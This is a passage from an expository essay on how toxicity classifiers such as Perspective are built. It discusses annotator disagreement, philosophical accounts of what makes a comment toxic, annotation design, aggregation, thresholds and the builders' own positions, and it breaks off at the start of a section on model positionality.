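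### How often people contradict themselves

Builders can measure labeling slips by showing the same person the same comment twice. Kralj Novak, Scantamburlo and colleagues (2022) did this with Slovenian tweets in *Handling Disagreement in Hate Speech Modelling*. With the labels reduced to "acceptable" and "unacceptable", a person gave the same answer both times for 90 percent of the tweets, while two different people agreed on 81 percent.

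If slips were the only cause of disagreement, two people would disagree about as often as one person does with herself, or 10 percent of the time. In fact they disagreed 19 percent of the time. A rough calculation can separate the two causes. Let *d* be the share of tweets on which two annotators have different settled views. They will disagree on 90 percent of those tweets, because a single slip now makes them agree, and on 10 percent of the rest:

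0.19 = 0.90*d* + 0.10(1 − *d*)

This makes *d* about 0.11. By this estimate, settled differences cause about half of the disagreements and inconsistency the other half. The calculation assumes that people are equally inconsistent about every tweet, although they probably waver more on borderline ones.

### Scoring a classifier against individuals

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used the same idea to build a method for evaluating classifiers. They try to estimate each person's stable answer, the one she would give most often if she could label a comment many times without remembering her earlier answers.

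Suppose that she departs from her stable answer 10 percent of the time. Two of her answers will match if both are stable (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or if both are departures (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they agree 82 percent of the time. Builders can observe how often repeated answers agree, but not how often people depart from their stable ones, so Gordon and colleagues run the calculation backwards. If *r* is the share of repeated pairs that disagree, the rate of departure *p* is

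*p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2

With *r* at 0.18, *p* comes out at 0.10, as it should.

They applied the method to a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments with about 100,000 repeated labels. Hardly anyone had labelled the same comment more than twice, so they pooled comments on which annotators had split in similar proportions. Among comments that 55 to 60 percent of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29 percent of the time, which gives a departure rate of 17.6 percent.

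The next step is to remove this noise from the vote. If *s* is the share of people whose stable answer is "toxic", and *p* is the chance that a person gives the opposite of their stable answer, then the share who say "toxic" on a given day will be *s*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *s*)*p*. With *p* at 0.176, a vote of six to four gives *s* = (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 65 percent. That still leaves about 35 percent whose stable answer is "not toxic".

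Gordon and colleagues draw ten stable answers for each comment and compare the classifier's verdict with each. If 60 percent of people stably call a comment toxic and 40 percent stably call it harmless, no single verdict can match the views of more than 60 percent, however good the algorithm.

In 2021, Gordon and colleagues imagined a classifier that always gives the majority's answer, which would get a perfect score on an ordinary test. When tested against individual annotators' stable judgements, it caught only 49 percent of the "toxic" ones, because the rest were about comments that most annotators had called harmless. Its chance of ranking a toxic example above a harmless one, the measure that Wulczyn and colleagues used, fell from 1 to 0.73. For a real model with a popular design from the Kaggle competition, the same measure fell from 0.97 to 0.73. In a task where people chose which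 meaning a word had in a sentence, however, the majority's answer matched 99.7 percent of stable answers.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Gordon and colleagues checked their method of correcting labels for noise on 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times. The correction moved the scores only about a third of the way from those for raw labels to those for each person's most frequent answer, so some noise probably remained. A second way of estimating the noise raised the 49 percent to 62 percent. The limit of 0.73 also applies only to yes-or-no verdicts. A classifier with graded scores could still rank a comment that nine in ten people find toxic above one that six in ten do. Gordon and colleagues respond that a platform must eventually decide whether to remove a comment.

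They also concede that someone who changes her answer has not always made a mistake, because she may be content with either answer. A person can also give the same wrong answer every time, which is harder to fix.

### Two cases

In an invented example, a comment puts three pairs of brackets around a journalist's surname, a mark that antisemites use to single out Jews. An annotator, Omar, has never seen the mark, so he labels the comment harmless and would give it the same label if asked again.

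Two other annotators, Ruth and Daniel, read the remark from the Wikipedia talk page: "Did you even read the source before deleting my paragraph? Embarrassing." Both have seen the whole thread and know that the editor who deleted the paragraph had not read the source. Ruth calls the remark toxic because contempt drives people away even when the complaint is fair. Daniel calls it harmless because someone who deletes other people's work without reading the source should be told so bluntly.

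Moral philosophers explain disagreements like these in several ways. Omar's label can count as a mistake under all of these explanations, but they differ on Ruth and Daniel.

### A fact that some annotators miss

A realist about toxicity holds that a comment is toxic or not, whatever anyone thinks of it. One argument for this view comes from how people respond to correction. When Omar learns what the brackets mean, he will say that he was wrong about the comment, not that his taste has changed. People also give reasons for calling a remark disrespectful, and they think ignorance and prejudice make a judge less reliable.

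Realists need not trust the majority. Fleisig and colleagues point out that researchers confuse two senses of "bias". An annotator is statistically biased if her labels are far from the average, and socially biased if she is prejudiced. If nine annotators miss the brackets and one recognises them, only the statistically biased annotator is right.

Ruth and Daniel's disagreement is harder for a realist to explain, because neither of them is missing information. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that people's different ways of life explain their moral disagreements better than the idea that some of them perceive moral facts badly. A realist can answer that experts also disagree persistently about plain matters of fact, such as a patient's diagnosis, and that this doesn't mean there is no right answer. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and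 Basile, 2023) describes a study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 medical images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89 percent of them.

The comparison shows that disagreement alone does not refute realism. But while an operation or a later scan may settle a diagnosis, it is hard to say what would settle the argument between Ruth and Daniel. A realist has to say either that one of them is wrong, even if nobody may ever be able to prove it, or that the remark is a borderline case with no right answer.

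### A matter of readers' reactions

Jigsaw's definition suggests settling disagreements about toxicity by checking whether people leave the discussion. On this view, a comment is toxic if a certain kind of reader would react badly to it under suitable conditions, much as chocolate is toxic to dogs but not to people. This would explain why the Wikipedia project asked annotators about their own reactions.

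David Hume's 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste" gives a classic model for such judgements. It retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. The key shows that the two men had the finer palates, even though they were outnumbered. For Hume, a good judge has practice, has compared many examples and is free of prejudice.

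Omar fails this test because he lacks the knowledge a suitable reader would have. Ruth and Daniel both pass it. Hume accepted that good judges can differ blamelessly because of their temperament or the customs of their time and country. On this view, the remark is toxic to readers like Ruth and harmless to readers like Daniel, and neither is mistaken.

Critics of this account object that whether a comment is toxic then depends on which readers and conditions one picks. If the readers are a site's current users, abuse stops being toxic once the people who remain are used to it. If the readers must be free of prejudice, someone first has to decide what counts as prejudice, which is often what people disagree about.

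A defender can reply that some conditions are neutral enough to state in advance: the reader knows the vocabulary, has seen the thread and is paying attention. Builders can check each of these. They still have to choose the readers, but part of the obscure question of what "toxic" means becomes a plainer question about who should have the authority to decide.

### A community's norms

Sheth and colleagues note that teenage friends often insult one another, but the same words would be cruel in a support group for bereaved parents. A relativist concludes that a comment is toxic only relative to some community's norms. Gilbert Harman, who defended moral relativism, compared moral judgements to judgements of motion. A passenger can be still relative to the train and moving relative to the ground, and it makes no sense to ask whether the passenger is moving absolutely.

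Omar's label is wrong by the norms of any community that condemns antisemitism. But on a forum where antisemitism is normal, the brackets violate no norm, and an annotator who called them toxic would be mistaken by the forum's own standard. This seems to make every dissenter wrong by definition. The relativist answers that describing a forum's norms is not the same as endorsing them. The company that hosts the forum can use its own norms to condemn the forum, and a dissenting member can appeal to principles that the forum professes but ignores.

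This answer does not help with Ruth and Daniel, who both belong to the Wikipedia community but interpret its norms differently. Even experienced people who share the same rules can disagree in this way. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which expert moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed with one another about 29 percent of removed posts. A relativist could divide the community into smaller groups until everyone in each group agreed, but a norm shared by a handful of people is hard to tell apart from a personal opinion.

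### A word that describes and judges

In his 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Bernard Williams called concepts such as courage and brutality "thick" because they describe something and evaluate it at once. "Rude", the first word of Jigsaw's definition, also does both. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that calling behaviour rude condemns it, but that the word applies only to behaviour of a kind that offends by showing a lack of respect.

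On this account, Omar's mistake is that he misdescribes the comment, because he does not know that the brackets express contempt for Jews. Ruth and Daniel agree that the remark is blunt and scornful, but disagree about whether scorn is out of place when someone has earned it.

If so, perhaps builders should separate description from judgment, by asking annotators only whether a comment mocks someone or mentions a religion and letting the platform decide what to condemn. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests people can partly separate the two. Annotators were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited.

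Descriptive questions can reduce disagreement, but annotators will still need a sense of what counts as disrespect. John McDowell's work on thick concepts suggests that someone who does not understand the point of condemning disrespect could not extend a list of disrespectful features to new cases, because the features have little in common except that they are disrespectful. For example, no list would have included triple brackets before antisemites began putting them around Jewish names.

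In 1956, W. B. Gallie proposed a reason why people like Ruth and Daniel keep arguing. He argued that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are *essentially contested*. People agree that these concepts stand for something valuable, but they weigh its parts differently and have no neutral way to decide who is right. A good discussion requires both respect and honesty. Ruth gives more weight to respect and Daniel to honesty, and each can see that the other has a case.

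Two people whose dispute cannot be settled may be using two concepts with the same name. Gallie answered this objection by arguing that both sides are trying to follow the same admired example, and that competing to follow it well can improve both views. His answer is less convincing for toxicity, a recent label with no admired example behind it, than for the older ideals of civility and free discussion. A builder could end the argument over the word by defining "toxic" as "contains a threat or a slur", but Ruth and Daniel would then argue about which non-toxic comments the site should remove.

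Even so, this account fits both cases best. It explains how Omar can be wrong without implying that Ruth or Daniel is wrong. The response-dependent account is more useful to a builder who wants something to test.

On none of these accounts does losing a vote make a label wrong. They have different implications for when a builder may treat a minority label as a mistake:

| Account | The label is a mistake if | What the builder needs to find out |
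|---|---|---|
| Realist | The annotator has missed the fact | Whether ignorance or prejudice affected the judgement |
| Response-dependent | A suitable reader would not react that way | Whether the annotator knew the vocabulary, saw the thread and paid attention |
| Relativist | It misstates the relevant community's norms | Which community the annotator had in mind |
| Thick or contested concept | It depends on a misdescription | The annotator's reasons |

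### Perspectivism and its critics

Most datasets contain none of the information in the last column. Perspectivists propose that builders at least keep the individual labels, because disagreement may be informative. Cabitza and colleagues distinguish weak perspectivists, who collect many labels for each item but may still combine them into one, from strong perspectivists, who keep all the labels when they train or test the model.

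The simplest strong method is to repeat each comment in the training data once for every label it received. Kralj Novak and colleagues trained hate speech models this way in English, Italian and Slovenian. On new data, their models agreed with annotators about as well as annotators agreed with one another, with alphas of 0.57 to 0.60 in both comparisons. The models did much worse at telling rare violent comments from the rest.

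Perspectivists can hold any of the philosophical accounts. Even a realist has a reason to keep minority labels, since the only annotator who recognises a slur may be in the minority. Cabitza and colleagues make a similar point about difficult cases, where there can be few real experts and most annotators can be wrong.

Valette (2024) argues in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?* that perspectivists mistake sincerity for truth. An honest label shows how an annotator saw a comment, but not necessarily whether the comment is toxic. It may also reflect tiredness, hunger or worry, since annotation is repetitive and badly paid. This criticism is strong if toxicity is a fact independent of readers' responses, but weaker if toxicity depends on them, because sincere reactions are then the evidence a classifier's builder needs. Even then, a tired annotator's reaction is poor evidence.

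He also complains that perspectivists do not fight discrimination but make it "visible, measurable and computable". This raises the worry that perspectivism dignifies prejudice. A third annotator, Karl, might know exactly what the brackets mean, agree with the sentiment and label the comment harmless. His answer would be stable, informed and sincere, so explaining the brackets would correct Omar's label but not Karl's. The disagreement deconvolution would count Karl among the people a classifier should satisfy, and a dataset that keeps every label would record his as one more perspective.

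A perspectivist can reply that keeping a label is not the same as endorsing it. Majority voting does not reliably remove prejudice either, since prejudice decides the label wherever most annotators share it. Builders also cannot simply discard outliers. A filter that removes Karl from one panel will also remove another panel's only annotator who recognises the brackets, because the two cannot be told apart by their votes alone.

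This reply justifies storing Karl's label, but leaves open how much weight it should have in training a classifier. Fleisig and colleagues, who are sympathetic to perspectivism, criticise its supporters for not stating the limits of acceptable disagreement. Annotators might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Fleisig and colleagues recommend that builders set such limits openly before collecting labels. To catch careless work without punishing dissent, builders can check whether each annotator's own labels are consistent, and include a few comments whose answers they are prepared to fix in advance.

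If the comment with the brackets is one of these, the builders have decided not to count Karl's view of it. That is a value judgement, which other people can challenge once the builders have published it. Omar, by contrast, only needs someone to tell him what the brackets mean.

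## What do the builders decide before and during training?

Builders who choose the label for the comment with the brackets know that they are making a value judgement. Many of their other choices, such as how to word a question or count votes, also affect whose standard the classifier learns, even though they look purely technical.

### Defining toxicity

Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both disrespectful in some way and likely to drive people away. Perspective's annotators had different instructions, quoted by Rieder and Skop, which defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that under this wording a comment needs to meet only one of the two conditions.

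The difference matters for comments that meet only one condition. "Did you even read the source before deleting my paragraph? Embarrassing" is rude, but it may not drive anyone away from a talk page whose editors are used to rudeness. In that case, it is toxic under the annotators' instructions but not under the public definition. Someone might also argue politely that women lack the temperament for engineering. If that comment is likely to make women engineers leave the thread, it is toxic under the instructions whether or not the annotator finds it disrespectful. Website operators who read only the public definition will therefore expect the classifier to flag a narrower range of comments than it does.

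By contrast, the question in the Wikipedia dataset required both parts because it joined them with "that is", so labels from the same group of builders don't all measure the same thing.

Both versions assume that toxicity drives people away, and Hartmann and colleagues cite several studies that complicate this. In an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there and the amount they read. Saveski and colleagues found that toxic conversations on Twitter had larger and deeper reply trees than other conversations. The experiment is stronger evidence because, in the Twitter study, a heated topic could have produced both the toxicity and the replies.

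Some people may still leave despite these findings. Total activity can rise while the person under attack gives up, and some of those who stay may be there only to defend themselves. But the findings do show that "likely to make people leave" is incomplete until someone specifies which people. Perspective's founders had particular people in mind when they met the women Gamergate had targeted, but the instructions referred only to "a user", who could be anyone.

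Rieder and Skop also object that the word "toxic" does not distinguish between trolling, intent to harm and justified outrage. A definition based on rudeness favours speakers who can make their point politely, so a man who swears at a racist abuser may get a higher toxicity score than the abuser, if the abuser keeps his language clean. Rules of civility can protect people with little power by guaranteeing them some respect, but they can also require people to stay calm about their own mistreatment.

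### What the annotators see

Like its annotators, Perspective evaluates each comment by itself. Rieder and Skop note that a system could also use the rest of the conversation, readers' votes or the author's earlier comments. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective processes only the first 501 characters of a comment, a limit missing from its published documentation. An insult after that point does not affect the score.

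A classifier that sees a comment without its context gives friends' teasing the same score as a stranger's abuse in the same words. It can also score a complaint that quotes a slur much like the slur itself, which puts people who talk about abuse at a disadvantage.

Builders leave context out partly because it makes labeling more work. Schouten and colleagues had native speakers label Reddit comments within their threads, but thought it impractical to have anyone read dozens of messages for a single label, so they cut the threads into chains of replies, at least three comments long and ideally five. Privacy is another reason. A classifier that considers who is speaking to whom needs data about both people, which Hartmann and colleagues warn exposes the groups least able to bear the risk.

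Builders also choose which comments annotators see. Schouten and colleagues suspected that toxicity was rare in their 4.5 million Reddit comments, so they first used GPT-4o, a language model, to pick out hate speech, and kept the roughly 10 percent of comment chains it selected. They expected to miss little toxic content, because such models tend to label too much as toxic. Still, if the model missed a kind of abuse, the annotators had few chances to correct the error.

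### Which question the annotators answer

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, in which the builders ask people for their own view of a comment, from prescriptive annotation, in which the builders write a rule and ask people to apply it whether or not they agree with it.

To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets. The last column shows Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does.

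| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9 percent | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7 percent | 0.78 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5 percent | 0.15 |

The control group shows that the detailed guidelines were what raised agreement. People who got the official-sounding question with only a short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal feelings, and they disagreed about much the same posts. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views. Perspective's annotators had a one-sentence definition and eight examples, which is closer to the control group's guidance than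 to detailed guidelines.

A kappa of 0.78 shows that people applied the same rule, but not that the rule was a good one. Whoever writes it may leave out the views of people who had no part in the writing. Even long guidelines, such as the 300 pages for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021, have gaps in which annotators must use their own judgement. The advantage of a written rule is that people can read it and object to it, whereas the standard behind a majority of personal reactions isn't written down.

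Descriptive annotation shifts the problem from who writes the rule to who labels the comments. If the labels are meant to record what people think, builders must decide which people and recruit enough of them for every comment. Röttger and colleagues estimate that this would take dozens or even hundreds of annotators per comment. They don't consider either method better in general, but they criticize datasets that fall between the two, which neither record the range of opinion nor apply one standard consistently.

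The wording of the question put to annotators matters even when the rule is fixed and the alternative wordings are logically equivalent. If a forum bans obscene language, for example, the classifier's builders could ask annotators whether a comment contains obscene language and let software apply the ban, or they could ask whether the comment breaks the rule.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people answer differently when asked whether an item has a prohibited feature than when asked whether it breaks a rule. Their experiment used four imaginary codes, each of which prohibited three features. One was the dress code that Fleisig and colleagues mention, and the others covered school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments on a forum. The researchers collected 2,000 images or texts for each code. Twenty people said which features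 each item had, and another 20 said whether it broke the code.

In all four settings, people were more willing to report a prohibited feature than a violation. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, but less than 8 for clothes and comments. Significantly different labels were given to 3.5 percent of the comments, although with 20 people in each group, the test could detect only large differences.

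Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the gap between feature and violation judgments arose because people judging violations knew what the question was for. They told a third group the purpose, which for comments was to decide whether a text was "respectful", and the gap remained. They suggest instead that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone, whereas a mistake about a feature only makes a description inaccurate. This fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

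Classifiers trained on the feature labels were harsher than people who judged violations. On the forum comments, switching a small model to violation labels raised its accuracy by 5.5 percent, while replacing it with a larger model raised accuracy by 2.1 percent. These results varied considerably between training runs, so the exact comparison is uncertain, but it suggests that builders who work only on better algorithms may be neglecting a cheaper improvement.

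Balagopalan and colleagues classify both of Röttger's methods as descriptive in their own sense, since neither asks whether a post breaks a rule. They also cite Perspective as a rule-enforcing system whose builders used this kind of label. Its annotators rated how toxic comments were, and websites use its scores to decide whether to reject comments. Some of those annotators would probably have let a comment stand if they had been asked whether to reject it instead of how toxic it was.

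### Who answers, and on what terms

When builders advertise a task on a crowdsourcing site, their annotators come from the people who use that site. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) reports that 1,862 of the Wikipedia annotators were between 18 and 30, and only 30 were over 60. With ten labels per comment, most comments almost certainly had no label from anyone over 60.

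Working conditions also affect the answers. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) studied people who label misogynistic tweets on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where whoever posts a task can reject the work and refuse to pay for it. Rejections lower a worker's approval rating, and a low rating closes off other tasks. The researchers themselves accepted only workers with more than 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95 percent.

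In interviews, all nine workers said they did the work mainly for money. Most put the instructions ahead of their own opinions. One explained that "being subjective is a big no-no for me on MTurk", because some clients withhold payment over subjective criteria. Another followed clients' definitions of hate speech even when she disagreed with them. A man with more than four years on the site felt he had earned enough standing to take his own view, and assumed clients were paying for his experience.

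This obedience is useful for prescriptive annotation but a problem for descriptive annotation, because a worker who fears having work rejected may answer "How toxic is this to you?" with a guess at what the client wants to hear. Some of the agreement in a crowdsourced dataset could then come from workers guessing which answers will get them paid, though nine interviews can't show how much. The usual safeguards against careless work, such as test questions with fixed answers, give workers a further reason to guess.

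Annotators can also carry over standards from their work for other clients. One woman said earlier tasks had conditioned her to reserve "hate speech" for something close to a call for violence. A man wanted a third option for a tweet he found borderline, but the form offered only two, so he chose "hate speech". He also said his answers could depend on his mood that day.

In the same study, 109 other workers each labeled 30 tweets. Their "accuracy" was how often they matched labels that three of the researchers had agreed on. In the first half of the task, left-leaning workers matched these labels 70 percent of the time, right-leaning workers 63 percent and centrists 58 percent. Right-leaning workers marked 42 percent of tweets as hate speech, compared with 29 percent for left-leaning workers.

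Hettiachchi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are not the truth. The left-leaning workers may have been better at recognising misogyny, or they may just have shared the researchers' idea of it. A builder who dismisses the workers with the lowest accuracy can't tell which explanation is right either, and may end up with workers who think like the builder.

Some builders now have a language model do most of the labelling. For their Reddit dataset, Schouten and colleagues had GPT-4o label 125,000 comments for training, while native speakers labelled just under 3,000 for testing. This avoids the problem of frightened workers, but the training labels then follow whatever standard the model acquired from its developers.

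### From ten answers to one label

Aggregation can reverse a target label without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 20 percent of the people in group A find a certain comment toxic, and 90 percent of the people in group B do. A builder hires ten annotators, seven from A and three from B. The expected number of "toxic" votes is

7 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.9 = 4.1

With three annotators from A and seven from B, it is

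3 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.9 = 6.9

Under a majority vote, the typical label changes from harmless with the first panel to toxic with the second. Chance makes little difference, since at least six members choose "toxic" about 12 percent of the time on the first panel and about 91 percent of the time on the second.

Other rules treat the same two panels differently.

| Rule | Seven from A, three from B | Three from A, seven from B |
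|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmless | Toxic |
| Average of all votes | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Toxic if at least three people say so | Toxic | Toxic |
| Average of the two groups' rates | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The average vote still depends on how many annotators come from each group. Requiring only three votes to remove a comment protects group B even when it is outnumbered, but it also removes a comment that most of group A finds acceptable. Calculating each group's rate of toxic votes and then averaging those rates makes the number of annotators from each group irrelevant. The builders must then decide which groups to recognise and whether a small group should count as much as a large one.

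*Designing Evaluations* describes a simple classifier trained on majority-vote labels. It was worst at predicting the answers of annotators who often disagreed with the majority, which is unsurprising because its training data left out their dissent. A second model, which also received each annotator's age, gender and education, did better for the dissenters, but its accuracy was less even across demographic groups. Builders can also keep annotators' labels separate, but they then need another way to reach a decision.

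### Thirty classifiers

In 2017, Binns and colleagues tested whether a classifier inherits the standards of the people who labelled its data. They used the Wikipedia toxicity labels and compared male and female labellers, mainly because balanced samples were easiest to draw by gender. They stressed that they were demonstrating a method, not trying to establish general facts about gender and offence.

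The researchers kept only comments with labels from at least one man and one woman. For each comment, they drew ten labels at random from the women and averaged them, then did the same for the men and for a balanced mixture. The same person's label could come up more than once in a draw. They repeated this to make ten training sets of each kind, and trained one classifier on each set, 30 in all. The classifiers used a simple algorithm that gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words. They then tested every classifier on new comments with women's, men's and mixed labels.

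The table shows the average results on women's and men's labels. The true positive rate is the share of toxic comments that a classifier catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags as toxic.

| Whose labels trained the classifier | True positives, women's labels | True positives, men's labels | False positives, women's labels | False positives, men's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
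| Women's | 42.7 percent | 46.7 percent | 2.7 percent | 2.6 percent |
| Men's | 42.0 percent | 46.4 percent | 2.5 percent | 2.2 percent |
| Both | 45.2 percent | 49.8 percent | 3.2 percent | 3.0 percent |

Even the classifiers trained on women's labels matched men's judgements better than women's. They caught 467 of every 1,000 comments that men found toxic, compared with 427 of every 1,000 that women found toxic.

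Binns and colleagues describe this as unfair to women because the classifiers produce more false positives when predicting women's judgements. Their table gives little support for that description. For the classifiers trained on women's labels, the false positive rates are 2.7 and 2.6 percent. The gap in false negatives is larger. The classifiers missed 57.3 percent of the comments that women found toxic, compared with 53.3 percent for men, so by women's standards the main problem was under-flagging.

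A difference in standards may not have caused the gap. Training on women's labels instead of men's changed the true positive rates by less than one percentage point. Testing on women's labels instead of men's lowered them by four to five points, regardless of whose labels were used for training. This suggests that the women's labels were harder for any classifier to predict.

There are two plausible reasons. Women agreed with one another slightly less than men did, and the average comment had labels from only about half as many women as men. Ten labels drawn from three women still reflect only three people's opinions, so an average of women's labels depends more on the quirks of a few individuals. A fairer comparison would have used equal numbers of men and women for each comment.

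Binns and colleagues report that women gave slightly lower toxicity scores than men, by 0.043 points, and conclude that women found the comments less toxic. But in both tests, the classifiers trained on women's labels flagged slightly more comments than those trained on men's. The dataset's scale could explain this discrepancy, because its lowest number, −2, means "very toxic". Unless the researchers reversed the scale, a lower score would mean that women found the comments more toxic.

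The mixed classifiers caught the most toxic comments in every test, but they also wrongly flagged more harmless ones. They may simply have flagged comments more readily, so the result doesn't necessarily favor balanced panels. The study is a good example of how to look for a mismatch, by varying whose labels train a classifier and whose labels test it, but it is weak evidence that classifiers reflect women's standards less well than men's.

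Builders can also alter what a model learns from a given set of labels. After Perspective's launch in 2017, outsiders noticed that words such as "gay" and "black" raised its toxicity scores. These words appeared more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones, so the model had learned to associate them with toxicity. Rieder and Skop describe how Jigsaw's researchers listed 51 identity terms and added Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data as harmless examples, until the terms were no more common in toxic text than other words. This worked for the words on the list, which covered ethnicity, sexual orientation, age and disability but not social class.

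### Setting the threshold

A website that sets its own threshold trades over-flagging against under-flagging, and arithmetic can turn its view about which is worse into a number. Let *p* be the probability that a comment is toxic, *W* the harm of removing a harmless comment, and *M* the harm of leaving up a toxic one. Removing the comment does less expected harm when (1 − *p*)*W* is smaller than *pM*, which means when

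*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If removing a harmless comment is as bad as leaving up a toxic one, the site should remove comments whose probability of being toxic is above 0.5. If removing a harmless comment is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8, which is Coral's default. A threshold of 0.7, which is common in research, implies that a wrongful removal is a little more than twice as bad as a miss.

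These ratios would describe a site's real priorities only if Perspective's scores were true probabilities, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that they are not. They also found that researchers often don't report the threshold they used. Whoever set the threshold still decided how to weigh the two harms, but readers can't work out that weighting from the threshold.

The formula also assumes that everyone agrees on which comments are toxic. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.55 to the comment that 20 percent of group A and 90 percent of group B find toxic. With a threshold of 0.5, the site removes the comment, though 80 percent of group A find it acceptable. With a threshold of 0.7, the site leaves it up, though 90 percent of group B find it toxic. Any single threshold either over-flags for A or under-flags for B.

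Retraining a classifier can also change which comments a threshold catches, even if the number stays the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without letting users stay on an old version. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a well-known collection of text snippets for testing language models, about 10,000 snippets moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic snippets by 49 percent. A website that had chosen its threshold before such an update might have become far more permissive without its operators intending it.

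A threshold cannot make up for the wrong definition. Gervais and colleagues, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets from the US Congress. Their measure combined the share of uncivil tweets caught with the share of flags that were correct. At the best possible threshold, Perspective scored 0.33, where 1 is perfect.

### The builders themselves

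The people who make these choices have employers, clients and budgets. Rieder and Skop offer the closest look at the builders of a toxicity classifier. They interviewed Lucas Dixon, Jigsaw's former chief scientist, and people at the New York Times, the Wikimedia Foundation and Coral. They also read Jigsaw's code and public documents. But they had no access to Google's internal decisions, so they could often see what Jigsaw had chosen but not who had argued for it or what the alternatives were.

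Their interviews show how office routines can end up in a classifier. The New York Times' moderators had been tagging rejected comments for about a decade before anyone thought of training a model on the tags. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the paper, said that most rejected comments got the single tag "inflammatory", and that the paper would have used finer categories had it known the tags would be used for training. That tag, a shortcut for busy moderators, became one of Perspective's categories, available to any website.

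Google also had a commercial interest in the project. Dixon told Rieder and Skop that "a healthy internet is a good internet for Google", because people might otherwise retreat to closed platforms. This helps explain why Google paid for a free service, although it doesn't show that the interest affected any particular label. Publishers had unequal influence. The Times could offer Jigsaw millions of moderated comments and help to design new tools, while a small news site could only choose among finished models.

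Jigsaw had only about 50 employees and got much of its technical help from the public. Around 4,500 teams entered its first Kaggle competition on toxic comments. According to Rieder and Skop, the winners seem to have succeeded mainly because they combined several ways of representing words as numbers and created more training examples by translating comments into other languages and back. The contest rewarded teams for predicting the labels that Jigsaw supplied, so a team could not win by showing that the labels were wrong.

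Studies of other kinds of data work suggest that such pressures are common. Passi and Jackson (2018) spent six months with a corporate data science team and found that its members and their colleagues negotiated over which numbers and models to trust, rather than settling the matter by calculation alone. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) observed two companies that label images and found that the priorities of clients and managers strongly shaped how annotators interpreted the data. Hettiachchi and colleagues modelled their interviews on that study and likewise concluded that annotators' answers reflect the structures they work under as well as their personal traits. The first two studies weren't about toxicity, though, so they can only suggest what to look for.

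There is much less evidence about builders' own values than about annotators'. Researchers have asked thousands of annotators about their politics, religion, moral values and attitudes to race, and have compared the answers with their labels. The evidence about builders comes mostly from a few interviews and from documents that their employers chose to publish, so it is hard to say whether builders' views differ from those of the annotators they hire, or whether the people who write the definition would agree with the resulting labels. Builders could find out by labelling some of the comments themselves, as one data scientist has done to see where he stood among the annotators.

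## Whose judgements do classifiers turn out to match?

The data scientist Scott Cambo labelled 97 Wikipedia comments while he and Darren Gergle were developing the idea of model positionality. A classifier's output is the same kind of label that an annotator gives a comment, so Cambo and Gergle reasoned that they could put annotators, classifiers and themselves on one map and see who was close to whom.

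### Knowledge from a position

The idea comes from feminist philosophy of science. In a 1988 essay, Donna Haraway criticised what she called the "god trick" of presenting knowledge as if nobody in particular had produced it. She argued that everyone sees from somewhere, and that a description that hides the viewer also hides what that viewer was badly placed to notice. She also rejected the view that science is only rhetoric in pursuit of power. She argued instead for "situated knowledge", in which researchers become more objective by saying where they stand, because others can then check how things look from elsewhere.

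Many qualitative researchers now routinely describe their own position in relation to the people they study, which they call positionality, and reflect on how it affects their work, which they call reflexivity. Cambo and Gergle apply both practices to classifiers. A toxicity score looks neutral because a machine computed it. The machine can also score every comment on a site, but Cambo and Gergle warn against confusing this "virtual omnipresence with omniscience".

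A model's positionality is how the pattern of its answers compares with the patterns in people's answers, so a classifier can have one even though it has no opinions. This definition makes positionality measurable, but it is narrower than Haraway's idea, which also included the history that brought a person to a point of view.

### Annotator fingerprints

Annotators in the Wikipedia data can't be compared on the comments they both labelled, because any two are likely to share too few. Cambo and Gergle count 3,591 annotators, who gave nearly 1.6 million labels, or about 445 each, to 159,686 comments. If the comments were assigned at random, two average annotators would have only about 1.2 in common (445 × 445 / 159,686).

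Cambo and Gergle therefore compare how people label *kinds* of comment:

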